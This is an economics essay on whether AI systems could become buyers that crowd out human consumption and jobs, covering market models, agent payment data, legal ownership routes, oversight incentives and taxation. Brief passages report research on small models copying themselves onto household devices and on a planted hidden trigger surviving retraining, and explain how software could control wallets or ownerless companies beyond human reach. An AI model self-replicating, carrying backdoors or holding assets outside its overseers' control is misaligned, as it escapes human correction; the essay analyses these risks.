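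Suppose a region generates 100 units of electricity. Households want 40 of them and can pay at most 3 per unit. If a data centre earns 5 for every unit it uses, it can offer 4 and buy the entire supply.

The data centre in this example could belong to an ordinary company rather than an independent agent. The company could sell computing time to other companies, with a few rich people at the end of the chain, so people could lose access to necessities even under weak decoupling. Kulveit and colleagues are less clear about ownership. They write that AI systems "command a growing share of economic resources", which could mean that the systems manage people's assets or that they hold their own. People could, at least in principle, reclaim assets that the systems only manage.

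One reply is that new participants in a market sell things as well as buy them, and that secure property rights would let people share the gains. Households that owned the power station would receive 400 for its output and could import food or build a second station. A family that rents its home and has lost its wages would get nothing. High prices also encourage companies to generate more electricity, but companies can't create much new land.

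Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, puts this competition into a model that treats people and machines alike. Economists normally count spending on people's upkeep as consumption and spending on machines' upkeep as investment. In Korinek's model, both are "entities" that absorb output to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and both contribute to production:

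$$X_h + X_m = F(A_hL_h,\;A_mL_m,\;T)$$

Suppose each machine uses up 2 units of output a year. A machine that adds only 1 unit to production leaves 1 unit less for people, while one that adds 5 leaves 3 more available. Productive machines can therefore support a larger human population, provided that people get some of the surplus.

Who gets an economy's output depends on who controls its resources. Machines might start with some property and accumulate more because they are more productive or more patient than people. They might also use manipulation or force, and Korinek gives computer viruses as an example. Marginal Revolution mentions research into whether small AI models could copy themselves onto household devices. In one test, a model got AI software running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. An agent that spread this way would gain computing power without becoming any firm's customer.

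Korinek concludes that an economy run by and for machines is possible, and that the machines need not be conscious. This leaves open how machines would come to own anything. His definition in the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* requires an agent to act autonomously, sense its environment, act on it and pursue goals, but not to own anything. An investment program that manages customers' savings could meet all four conditions without having any money of its own.

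One of his suggested policies is a reservation for humanity, which would restrict some property rights to people. If the law allowed only people to own certain farmland, an independent agent couldn't buy it at any price. A guaranteed subsistence income would help less if machines kept bidding up the price of food.

### Machines whose aims drift

Korinek takes the machines' behaviour as given. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) study whether market prices would eliminate machines that make too many machines and too little for people.

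In the model, each firm uses one machine. The machine's software divides output between consumer goods and copies of the machine, and every copy inherits the software. People own the firms and a fixed supply of electricity, and decide how much of it each machine receives.

Suppose an efficient machine produces 1.5 units per generation: 1 copy to replace itself and 0.5 units of consumer goods. A copying error then creates a machine that makes 1.1 copies and 0.4 units of consumer goods. With the same electricity, its descendants multiply by 1.1 each generation, so their number grows a hundredfold in about 48 generations.

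If buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, the market can stop the spread of machines that copy themselves too much. Buyers pay nothing for these machines, so a firm that has one earns money only from the consumer goods it makes. The firm cuts the machine's electricity, and the faulty line dies out. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the faulty ones sell for the same price, receive the same electricity, and spread. In the only stable outcome, machines then make only machines and people consume nothing.

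Even almost perfect inspection fails. In Ely and Szentes's model, buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies a machine has made. Buyers can easily spot a large fault, but a small one barely affects the price. As the fault gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks faster than the advantage in copying.

For example, suppose the penalty equals 50 times the square of the fault. A machine that makes 10% too many copies gains 10% but loses 50%, so it disappears, while one that makes 1% too many gains 1% and loses only 0.5%, so it spreads. Better inspection would raise the 50, but some smaller fault would still spread. The result describes which outcomes are stable, not how long the change would take.

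In this model, people still own all the firms and electricity at the end, but machines and electricity have become worthless because they produce nothing that anyone can consume. Consumption falls to zero even though no independent buyer appears. The owners don't get rich either, so wealth collapses in market terms, unlike in the prosperous decoupling that the original argument describes.

The model probably makes drift look harder to stop than it is. In it, people can unplug a machine but can't rewrite its software, and each machine copies its own code. A real company can make every copy from a stored original and check that the files match. The model fits better if AI systems train their successors, because nobody can check a new system against an original. Marginal Revolution describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden trigger in coding models, and the trigger survived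 retraining on clean data. Since the researchers put the fault there themselves, the experiment shows that a fault can persist through retraining, but not that markets would favour it.

### Shops, simulated markets and agents with bitcoin

Automated agents have handled money in several trials, all of them small. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Anthropic's AI model, Claude, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people moved the goods. The shop began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800, partly because Claude bought metal cubes at an employee's suggestion and sold them at a loss. Newer models did better in a later trial. The organisers provided the capital and employees bought the goods with their own money, so Claude was buying inputs for a business.

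Microsoft researchers published a simulated marketplace the same year, in which agents acting for customers dealt with agents acting for businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times more from replying quickly than from offering better quality. Collison's hope that agents will reward good products therefore depends on agents comparing more offers than these did.

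The trial that came closest to independent agents used real bitcoin. According to an account excerpted by Marginal Revolution, an independent developer gave eight Claude agents and eight GPT-4o agents 1,000 satoshis each, with no instructions about how to use them. That amount is worth one dollar when a bitcoin costs $100,000. After a hundred rounds, four agents had roughly doubled their money, two had lost all of it, and the three richest held more than half of the total.

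The agents kept what they won during the experiment, but the developer had supplied the money and could end the trial. The payments were also transfers among the sixteen agents. If one agent pays another 100 satoshis, the total stays the same and no outside firm makes a sale. The result is some evidence of how quickly wealth can concentrate among agents, but little evidence of whether they would become customers.

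### Payments between programs

Payment systems built for software provide evidence on a larger scale. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* (2026) distinguishes purchases that an agent makes for a person, such as a flight, from small payments between programs for data or computing time. A person or company normally funds the wallet used for payments between programs, even though these payments can look like trade among independent agents.

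The most widely used system for payments by automated agents is x402. When a program requests data, the server replies with a price, and the program signs a payment in a digital token worth one dollar or a fraction of it. An intermediary records the payment on a public blockchain and covers the network fee, so someone with two wallets can pay himself millions of times at almost no cost.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 280 days of x402 payments on Base, one of the main blockchains for x402. They traced where each wallet's money came from and whether it ever reached someone outside the payer's own group. About 21% of payments, making up 54% of the value, were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group. Another 64% stayed within linked groups of wallets. Some of these groups could be the internal accounts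 of a legitimate platform, but payments within them are not evidence of outside customers.

Of the $44.1 million that changed hands, at most $20.3 million could have been genuine, and the researchers could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. Annualized, even the $20.3 million comes to about $26 million, or one dollar for every $800,000 that American consumers spend.

Other counts differ mainly in what they include. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers on Base over 30 days, or about five sellers for every buyer. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment with the same technical form on five blockchains, whether or not a program was buying anything.

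| Count | Period and coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026, without identified wash and test payments | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026, Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days in mid-2026, Base | 11.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Bitquery | August 2026, five blockchains | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

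Bitquery's large total has little to do with agents. A single contract that moves money between blockchains accounts for 88% of it. Two patterns make up 83% of the payments that Bitquery attributes to agents. On Base, one wallet paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days. On the Polygon blockchain, a few hundred wallets sent 5.7 million payments of one cent each to a few dozen recipients, totaling $57,000. The median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August.

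Money that circulates among one operator's wallets is a little like the loop of steel and robots, except that the steel loop produces more steel each round, while these payments may produce nothing. The operator funds the payments, and they stop when the operator loses interest.

A blockchain also can't show whether an AI system or a simple script controls a wallet, let alone whether it pursues its own aims, and none of these counts identifies an independent buyer. Many wallets still require a person's approval, which CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* identifies as an obstacle to automatic payments. Genuine purchases are mostly of small inputs such as data and computing time.

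### Can software own property?

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, two programs can already form a binding contract even if no person reviews it. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. American law doesn't recognise software as a person that can own what it buys, and Utah and Idaho have passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI.

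Software can control money without legally owning it. Anyone who has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it, and software can hold the key. If nobody else has a copy, the legal owner may be unable to stop the spending.

A program cannot legally own property, but it might be able to control property owned by a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed that a person could set up a limited liability company as its only member, write an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a fixed period, often 90 days. Bayern suggested that two such companies could own each other to avoid this, but a court might reject the arrangement.

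A trust is a more familiar device. A dog can't own money, but many American states allow its owner to leave money to a trustee who must spend it on the dog. Some also allow trusts for a purpose, with no human beneficiary and no time limit. A rich person could direct a trustee to buy computing time for an AI system for as long as the money lasts. The trustee would be the legal buyer, but the demand would come from the system's needs and the instructions of someone who might be long dead.

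Purchases by automated agents would be hard to find in economic statistics, which have no category for software as a buyer. An automated company's purchases would appear as investment or inputs. Some nonprofit spending counts as consumer spending in American accounts, so an AI system supported by a charity could even raise the measured consumption share. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* recommends watching for a fall in that share as a warning sign, which such spending could mask.

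Hadfield and Koh (2025) leave open which institutions markets with AI agents would need. Ownership is probably the most important of them for decoupling, because an agent that acts through a company or trust relies on courts to enforce its contracts and protect its assets. A legislature could withdraw that protection, or require a human owner who can collect the profits and stop the spending. Enforcing the rule would be much harder once the agent could move its money and computing to another country.

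## What the buyer changes for human jobs and oversight

A company deciding whether to keep an employee compares what she costs with what she brings in. Her own spending barely affects the decision, especially at a company that sells to other businesses, such as the software company Salesforce. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reports that Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support agents with AI.

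For any one task, the firm gains by keeping a person if

$$\text{premium} + (\text{errors avoided} \times \text{cost of an error}) > \text{extra cost of the person}$$

The premium is how much more customers pay because a person did the work. The cost of an error is what the firm itself loses, including any fines. The extra cost is the person's pay minus the price of having AI do the task, or her whole pay if she only checks the AI's work.

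A firm can therefore have three private reasons to keep employing a person. She may do the task better or more cheaply than AI, customers may pay more for a person's work, or her checks may prevent costly mistakes and meet a legal duty. Who the buyer is has little effect on the first reason but a large effect on whether customers will pay more for a person's work. It also affects the value of her checks, because buyers differ in what they can do when something goes wrong.

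### Work that people still do more cheaply

People may keep many jobs that AI could do. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo argues that most human work will escape automation because it isn't important enough to automate (Fortune, 2026). Computing power has other uses, so firms put it where it earns most. Suppose AI could do a receptionist's job with computing power that would earn $20 an hour in drug research. A hotel would have to pay $20 an hour for that computing power, so a receptionist who accepts $18 would keep her job.

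By the same reasoning, her wage has a ceiling. If computing power becomes so plentiful that the same amount costs $3 an hour, she has to accept less than $3 or leave. Restrepo expects labour's share of national income to fall towards zero even though people keep working.

Whether the hotel's guests are people matters here only because what counts as good work depends on the buyer. A guest with a complicated complaint may do better with a receptionist, but a booking program needs an answer in a fixed format within a fraction of a second, which no receptionist can give.

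### What people say they would pay, and what they pay

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same painting or piece of music lower when told that a machine had made it. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes a similar effect among listeners.

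Experiments with real money have found much less. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story written by GPT-4. They told half of them that ChatGPT had written it and led the others to believe it was by Jason Brown, an acclaimed author. Readers who were told that ChatGPT wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower. But when asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, the two groups made average offers that differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%. Even the readers who said they would pay more for human writing offered about the same under either label.

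The timing may explain part of this, since someone halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, whoever wrote it. The readers also made their offers in private, whereas some people presumably buy human-made things to be seen doing so.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design small computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. Another AI model wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent. Buyers could then pay up to a dollar to play one of these games for at least a minute instead of a basic version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. Game developers, graphic designers and other professionals did better than amateurs but still worse than the AI.

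Telling buyers who had designed a game made hardly any difference. Across the studies, with 1,025 participants in total, the AI's games led the human designers' games by 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed them and by 6.0 cents when they did. In one version, buyers learned that their money would go to the human designer, but this didn't help the human designers either. Before watching the AI work, amateur designers expected to beat it by 9 cents and professionals by 17 cents.

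This is fairly strong evidence against a large premium for this kind of product, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. The reported p-value of 0.79 implies a margin of error of about 6 cents, so the label could be worth up to 7 cents on a 37-cent game. AI also wrote the code for every game, so the label only indicated whose ideas were behind it. People who pay extra for a handmade bowl may not care who instructed a coding agent.

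Unique objects seem to do better. *What will be scarce?* (2026), by the economist Alex Imas, describes an experiment in which people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of human-made art by 44% but of AI-generated art by only 21%, apparently because bidders felt that AI could always make another.

### Could such work employ many people?

These experiments concern objects and entertainment. They don't show what people would pay for a human nurse or waiter, and many more people work in care and hospitality than in art.

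The case for human service rests mostly on how people already spend. In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, published by the Economic Innovation Group in February 2026, the economist Adam Ozimek pointed out that people still do many jobs that existing technology could have automated long ago. Imas gives the example of Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer staff and more machines, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. The example is suggestive but doesn't fully isolate the effect of staffing, because the company's chief executive also credited ceramic cups and better seats.

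Imas argues that such work will grow as AI makes other things cheap. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As food became cheaper and incomes rose, people could eat only so much, so they spent the rest of their money on other things. He cites an estimate that higher incomes, rather than changes in relative prices, explain over three quarters of such shifts between industries. Rich households today spend disproportionately on restaurants, entertainment and education, and he expects others to do the same as they get richer. He also thinks rich buyers would keep spending because the wish to have what others can't is hard to satisfy.

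Philip Trammell, who wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* with Patel, objected in a comment on the essay that what billionaires buy now is a poor guide to what everyone will buy after another century of inventions. He argued that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer than people were then, spend almost none of their income on live performers because inventors kept coming up with other things to buy.

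This seems right about the share of spending, but jobs can survive a falling share. If an economy grows tenfold while the share spent on human service drops from 20% to 5%, spending on it grows to two and a half times its original level. Imas claims only that labour's share won't fall to zero. Korinek is gloomier about similar jobs. According to *Don't write off human labor yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he and Megan Juelfs call them "nostalgic" work and expect governments to have to support people once the value of their labour falls below what they need to live on.

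### Buyers who only want the result

Both sides of that debate assume that the buyers are people. A company that buys something to use in its business has no reason to pay extra for human work unless its own customers will pay extra for it.

Suppose a hotel needs 400 prints for its rooms. Machine-made prints cost $30 each and an artist's cost $150, so choosing the artist's adds $48,000 to the bill. If the hotel sells 100,000 room nights a year, it recovers that extra cost within a year only if the artist's prints lead guests to pay 48 cents more a night. A data centre has no guests to charge, so it would buy the machine-made prints or none.

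An automated agent that spends a person's money can follow that person's preference for human work if the person states it. An agent buying for a firm would pay extra for human work only where the firm's customers do. An independent agent, spending its own wealth on its own aims, would presumably pay for human work only if humans did the job better.

A shift in buyers could therefore eliminate these jobs even if total demand didn't fall. In the earlier toy economy, people consumed 75 of an output of 100. Suppose they spent 20 of that on work they specifically wanted a person to do. After the layoffs, people consume 25 and firms buy the other 75 as investment. To support the same amount of human work, the remaining consumers would have to spend 80% of their budgets on it, up from 27%.

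Rich owners might sustain some of the demand for human service, since they can hire tutors, cooks and musicians. Weak decoupling could therefore preserve much personal service work, though the workers would depend on a small number of employers. Under strong decoupling, nobody would be left to pay extra for human service.

Even now, the person who wants a human worker isn't always the one who pays. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans working in fields such as education, care and hospitality, but insurers and governments pay for much of the care and teaching. A patient may strongly prefer a human nurse while her insurer looks only at costs and recovery rates.

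### When a reviewer is worth her pay

The third reason holds even if no one likes human work. Suppose a lender uses AI to make decisions. Each mistake costs the lender $500, and a reviewer costs $2 per decision.

| | Error rate of AI alone | Error rate after review | Saving per decision | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI | 1% | 0.2% | $4 | $2 |
| Better AI | 0.3% | 0.1% | $1 | $2 |

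With the earlier AI, the lender keeps the reviewer because she saves it twice what she costs. With the better AI, she saves only half her cost, so the lender lets her go. The error rate customers experience then rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, because the better AI alone makes more errors than the earlier AI and the reviewer did together.

The reviewer's job depends on how much a mistake costs the firm, which can be far less than it costs the victim. The lender might lose an average of $500 per mistake because each mistake does $5,000 of harm and one victim in ten is compensated. If only one in fifty were compensated, each mistake would cost the lender an average of $100. Review would then save only 80 cents even with the earlier AI, so the lender would never have hired the reviewer.

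Buyers therefore matter here through their ability to complain, sue or leave. Replacing human customers with companies needn't weaken that pressure. A corporate customer can write a $2,000 penalty into its contract, in which case review saves $4 per decision even with the better AI. A purchasing program might record every mistake and change suppliers within hours. But these buyers protect themselves, and mistakes often harm someone else. If an employer's software wrongly rejects a job applicant, he can't take his business elsewhere because he isn't the software company's customer.

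The firm could also review only the doubtful cases. If 80% of the better AI's mistakes fall in a tenth of its decisions, and the firm can tell which tenth, reviewing that tenth costs 20 cents and saves 80 cents per decision, averaged over all decisions. Nine in ten reviewers would then lose their jobs, even though the firm still values human judgement.

### The cost of keeping reviewers alert

The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer reads what she approves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that getting her to do so becomes more expensive as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a reviewer who almost never finds a mistake has little to gain from looking for one.

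Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at 5 cents and catches 80% of the AI's mistakes, while a glance catches none. The firm can't see how carefully she checks, so it pays a bonus for every decision that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, careful checking raises her chance of a bonus by 0.8 percentage points. For careful checking to be worth the effort, the bonus has to be at least $0.05/0.008, or $6.25.

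| AI error rate | Bonus needed for each correct decision |
|---|---|
| 10% | $0.63 |
| 1% | $6.25 |
| 0.1% | $62.50 |

Nearly every decision is correct with or without the reviewer, so the firm pays this bonus almost every time, and it can't recover the money by setting her basic pay below zero. At an error rate of 1%, it would pay over $6 for checks that save it $4. She therefore loses her job sooner than in the simpler example, where $2 bought her full attention.

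Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct, the cost of careful work grows without limit as AI errors become rarer, whatever formula sets the pay. They propose planting known errors for the reviewer to find. If the firm plants one in 5% of cases and pays $1.25 for each one she catches, careful checking earns her an extra 5 cents per case on average, however good the AI is.

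Planted errors work only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. Even if they keep a reviewer attentive, the firm still has little reason to pay that reviewer $2 to save $1. In the model, reviewers care only about money and effort. Many people also take pride in being careful, although Wharton doubts that professional norms are enough when the AI hardly ever fails. It suggests that some firms will drop human review and accept the occasional failure, while others will delay adopting AI or even choose a less reliable system that keeps staff alert.

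Reviewers also have to stay competent. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models professionals who gain skill when they handle a case the AI would have gotten wrong and lose skill when they leave a case to the AI. If they learn twice as fast as they forget, they must handle 83% of cases themselves to keep their skills when the AI fails on 10% of cases, and 98% when it fails on 1%. For radiology, the paper puts the share at more than 90%, which would use up most of the savings from buying the AI. The exact shares depend on the assumed learning rates, but the problem remains as long as people learn less from confirming a correct answer than from catching a wrong one.

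### Liability and insurance

How much a mistake costs the firm depends largely on liability law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its website's chatbot misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, so the company using the software bore the loss. However, C$812 wouldn't pay for much human review.

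Courts can also hold the AI's maker responsible. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, study how to divide liability between the maker, which chooses how accurate the AI is, and the person who relies on its predictions. A hospital, for example, has less financial reason to check the AI's diagnoses if the maker pays for every wrong one. Making the hospital pay gives it a reason to check, but then the maker gains from accuracy only if hospitals will pay more for it.

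Liability can also lead a firm to keep a reviewer who does nothing useful. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, observes that decision-makers often assume adding human oversight is a safe harbour. Suppose a person's signature makes a firm look careful enough to reduce the average cost of a mistake from $500 to $300. With the better AI, the signature saves 60 cents per decision. Someone who glances at the screen and signs might cost 20 cents, so the firm keeps her even though she catches no mistakes.

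Insurers have more reason to find out whether review works. If an insurer covers all but $50 of each mistake, reviewing the earlier AI's decisions saves the lender only 40 cents per decision and the insurer $3.60. The insurer could offer a discount to lenders that keep reviewers, or refuse to cover those that don't. With the better AI, the insurer's saving falls to 90 cents, and the insurer and lender together save less than the reviewer costs. Insurance can make firms take account of mistakes they would otherwise ignore, but it won't save reviewers' jobs once their work no longer reduces claims enough to cover their cost.

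Some insurers may prefer to avoid the risk altogether. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A firm whose policy contains such a clause bears the whole cost of its AI's mistakes, which gives it more reason to check the AI's work.

### Duties to keep a person in charge

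A law can require oversight even when it is unprofitable. The European Union's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and can override or stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

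These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments in effect from 27 July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act will probably protect fewer jobs than its wording might suggest, because it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A bank that makes a million credit decisions a year would spend $2 million reviewing them all at $2 each. Three supervisors who monitor the system and can stop it might cost $300,000, or 30 cents per decision. Regulators may eventually demand more, but a few well-trained people could satisfy the Act's oversight duty in a business that once employed hundreds.

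The EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, usually lets people ask for a human to reconsider a fully automated decision that has serious consequences for them, such as a refused loan. Unlike a premium for human service, this right doesn't depend on being a valuable customer.

The right to ask for a human decision depends on being a person. If a steelmaker's software turns down an order from a robot manufacturer, no individual has that right, and the sale is unlikely to count as a high-risk use under the AI Act. As automated firms trade more with each other, a growing part of the economy could fall outside these duties without any change in the law. Legislators could extend the duties to this trade, but that would depend on voters' power to make them.

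## Tax revenue when wages and consumption shrink

According to the tax revenue reply, a government that let wages and consumption shrink would cut its own income. It has a stronger reason to care than any one firm, because it loses tax on every wage that disappears, whichever firm stops paying it. Whether that is a reason to protect jobs depends on how easily the government could tax something else.

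### Where the money comes from now

OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) compares the 38 mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. These are the shares of total tax revenue in 2023, at all levels of government:

| Tax | OECD average | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 23.7% | 40.0% |
| Social security contributions | 25.5% | 23.5% |
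| Goods and services | 31.3% | 16.6% |
| Corporate income | 11.9% | 8.6% |
| Property | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| Other | 2.6% | 0.1% |

Personal income tax falls on dividends, rents and pensions as well as wages, but wages supply most of it. Across 29 countries, the tax averaged 8.6% of GDP, with 6.0 percentage points coming from wages and 0.5 from capital income (OECD, 2025). Labour taxes of all kinds bring in about half of revenue on average, according to an OECD official in The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). In the EU, labour supplied 51.5% of revenue in 2024, consumption 26.8% and capital 21.6% (European Commission, 2026).

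The US federal government relies even more heavily on people's incomes. Individual income and payroll taxes made up 85% of its receipts from October 2025 to April 2026, based on figures in the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Corporate income tax and customs duties each made up 6%. Tariffs have since proved an unreliable substitute. After the Supreme Court ruled against many of them, refunds left net tariff income for the fiscal year 11% lower, at about $173 billion, according to WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026).

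### A government that loses its wage taxes

Take a country that taxes wages at 30%, capital income at 15% and consumption at 10%.

| | Wages | Capital income | Consumption | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | 70 | 31 |
| After automation, same output | 20 | 80 | 40 | 22 |
| After automation, output doubles | 20 | 180 | 60 | 39 |

In the second row, 40 of income has moved from wages to capital, where the tax rate is half as high, so the government loses 6. It loses another 3 because people consume less. It could recover the 9 by raising any one of the three rates, if nobody changed their behaviour in response:

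| Tax raised | Old rate | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capital income | 15% | 26% |
| Consumption | 10% | 32.5% |
| Wages | 30% | 75% |

Growth could also make up the loss. If consumption rises with output as it does between the last two rows of the first table, revenue at the old tax rates returns to 31 once output reaches about 153. At 3% growth a year, that takes 14 years.

But governments usually spend more as the economy grows. The 39 they collect from a doubled economy is less than 20% of output, compared with 31% before, and they would need a capital rate of about 28% to keep the old share. They may also have to support people who have lost their jobs. If the government replaces half of the 40 in lost wages, it needs another 20. The capital rate then has to be about 22% if output has doubled and 51% if it hasn't grown. The tax revenue reply is therefore much stronger for a country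 where AI replaces workers without adding much to output.

### Moving the tax to consumption

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a tax on wages could ever raise, as a share of output:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{Y} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 18% when it is 20%, and just under 5% when it is 5%. Reaching these ceilings takes tax rates of 77% or more, so no government would want to get close.

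They recommend replacing wage taxes with consumption taxes while people remain the main consumers. A consumption tax also falls on wealth. Under a 25% tax on purchases, someone with 100 to spend can buy goods worth 80 and pays 20 in tax, the same amount as under a 20% tax on the 100 itself, whether the money came from wages or an inheritance. If the rate stays constant, owners gain no tax advantage by spending sooner, whereas a tax on capital income makes saving less rewarding.

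In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest economy without labour, the government could raise the consumption tax without limit and hand out the proceeds equally, so that everyone would consume almost the same amount without any loss of growth. In practice, smuggling, cash sales and people doing more for themselves at home limit consumption taxes. Korinek and Lockwood therefore allow some tax on ordinary returns to capital if the government can't raise the consumption tax far enough.

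They calculate that a consumption tax of 37.5% could raise all of America's current tax revenue, since revenue is about a quarter of GDP and consumption about two thirds. If human consumption fell to a quarter of GDP, raising the same revenue as a share of GDP would take a rate of 100%, which would double the price of everything people buy. A country that had become much richer might be able to manage with tax revenue that was a smaller share of GDP, but a consumption tax would not tax the output that nobody consumes.

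### Why sales between firms bring in little

Most rich countries tax consumption through a value-added tax (VAT). Every firm charges the tax on its sales but gets a credit for the tax it paid on its purchases. At a rate of 10%, the mine, the steelmaker and the carmaker from the earlier example would pay as follows:

| Firm | Tax charged on sales | Credit for tax on inputs | Paid to the government |
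|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Steelmaker | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Carmaker | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 10 |

The government receives 10% of the price of the car, no matter how many firms helped make it. Without the credits it would collect 19, and the three firms could save 9 by merging.

If a delivery company buys the car as equipment, it claims back the full 10 in tax. The government then collects nothing until people pay for deliveries. In a closed production loop, like the one with steel and mining robots, the credits cancel the tax on every sale. American states instead have sales taxes, which apply to some business purchases but exempt most goods that firms buy to resell.

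A tax on profits ought to do better, because the steel and robot firms do make profits. How much it raises depends largely on how quickly they can deduct what they spend on machines. A firm might earn 100 and spend it all on servers. If it has to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it deducts 20 in the first year and pays 16.8 in tax on the other 80, at the American federal rate of 21%. If it can deduct the full cost at once, its taxable profit is zero, and it can keep owing no tax every year as long as it reinvests everything.

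Borrowing can turn the tax into a subsidy. A firm might borrow 100 at 5% to buy a machine that brings in 105 a year later and is then worthless, so the investment breaks even before tax. The firm deducts the 100 immediately, which saves it 21 in tax on its other profits. A year later, it deducts the 5 in interest from the 105 and pays 21 in tax on the remaining 100. The firm gains about 1 from having the 21 for a year, even though the investment itself earned nothing.

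Recent American receipts fit this pattern. Corporate tax revenue fell by $77 billion, or 15%, in fiscal year 2025, and CBO attributed part of the drop to that year's tax law (The Fiscal Times, 2025). The law restored the immediate deduction for equipment. Corporate tax revenue then fell by another 24% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, while income and payroll tax receipts rose, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). These totals don't separate AI spending from other investment, but corporate tax revenue clearly isn't yet rising to offset any losses from other taxes.

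The OECD found that some governments have raised corporate tax rates, but many have also narrowed the tax base with reliefs for investment in energy, technology and research, according to ABC Color's *Colombia fue el país de la OCDE en el que más bajó* (2026).

### Tax that comes later

When a government lets a firm deduct its investment at once, it postpones the tax, and the postponed tax can grow. Suppose a firm makes a profit of 100, on which it would owe 21 in tax. It instead puts the 100 into machines and reinvests the returns, earning the machine economy's 25% a year. After ten years it has 931. If its owners then sell everything and take the money out, the government collects 21% of that, or 196. If the government had borrowed the missing 21 at 5% in the meantime, it would owe 34.

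In effect, the government owns 21% of the investment, because it gives up tax worth 21% of the cost and receives 21% of whatever the investment eventually pays out. On these numbers, it would be foolish to insist on collecting the tax early.

A tax on payouts works only if the payouts come. An owner who always reinvests never owes the tax, for the same reason that a machine that never pays out has no present value. A later legislature could also cut the rate just before the payout, or the firm could leave the country. US taxation of shareholders has a similar gap. Americans generally owe income tax on a rise in share prices only when they sell, and if they hold the shares until they die, their heirs owe no income tax on the gain up to that point.

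### Capital that can move

Workers rarely emigrate because of a tax increase, but a company can move its profits without moving anything else. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) describe in *Position* how multinational technology companies transfer software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. For example, a subsidiary might earn 100 in a country that taxes profits at 25%, then pay a licence fee of 90 to an affiliate in a country that taxes them at 5%. The first country collects 2.5 in tax instead of 25.

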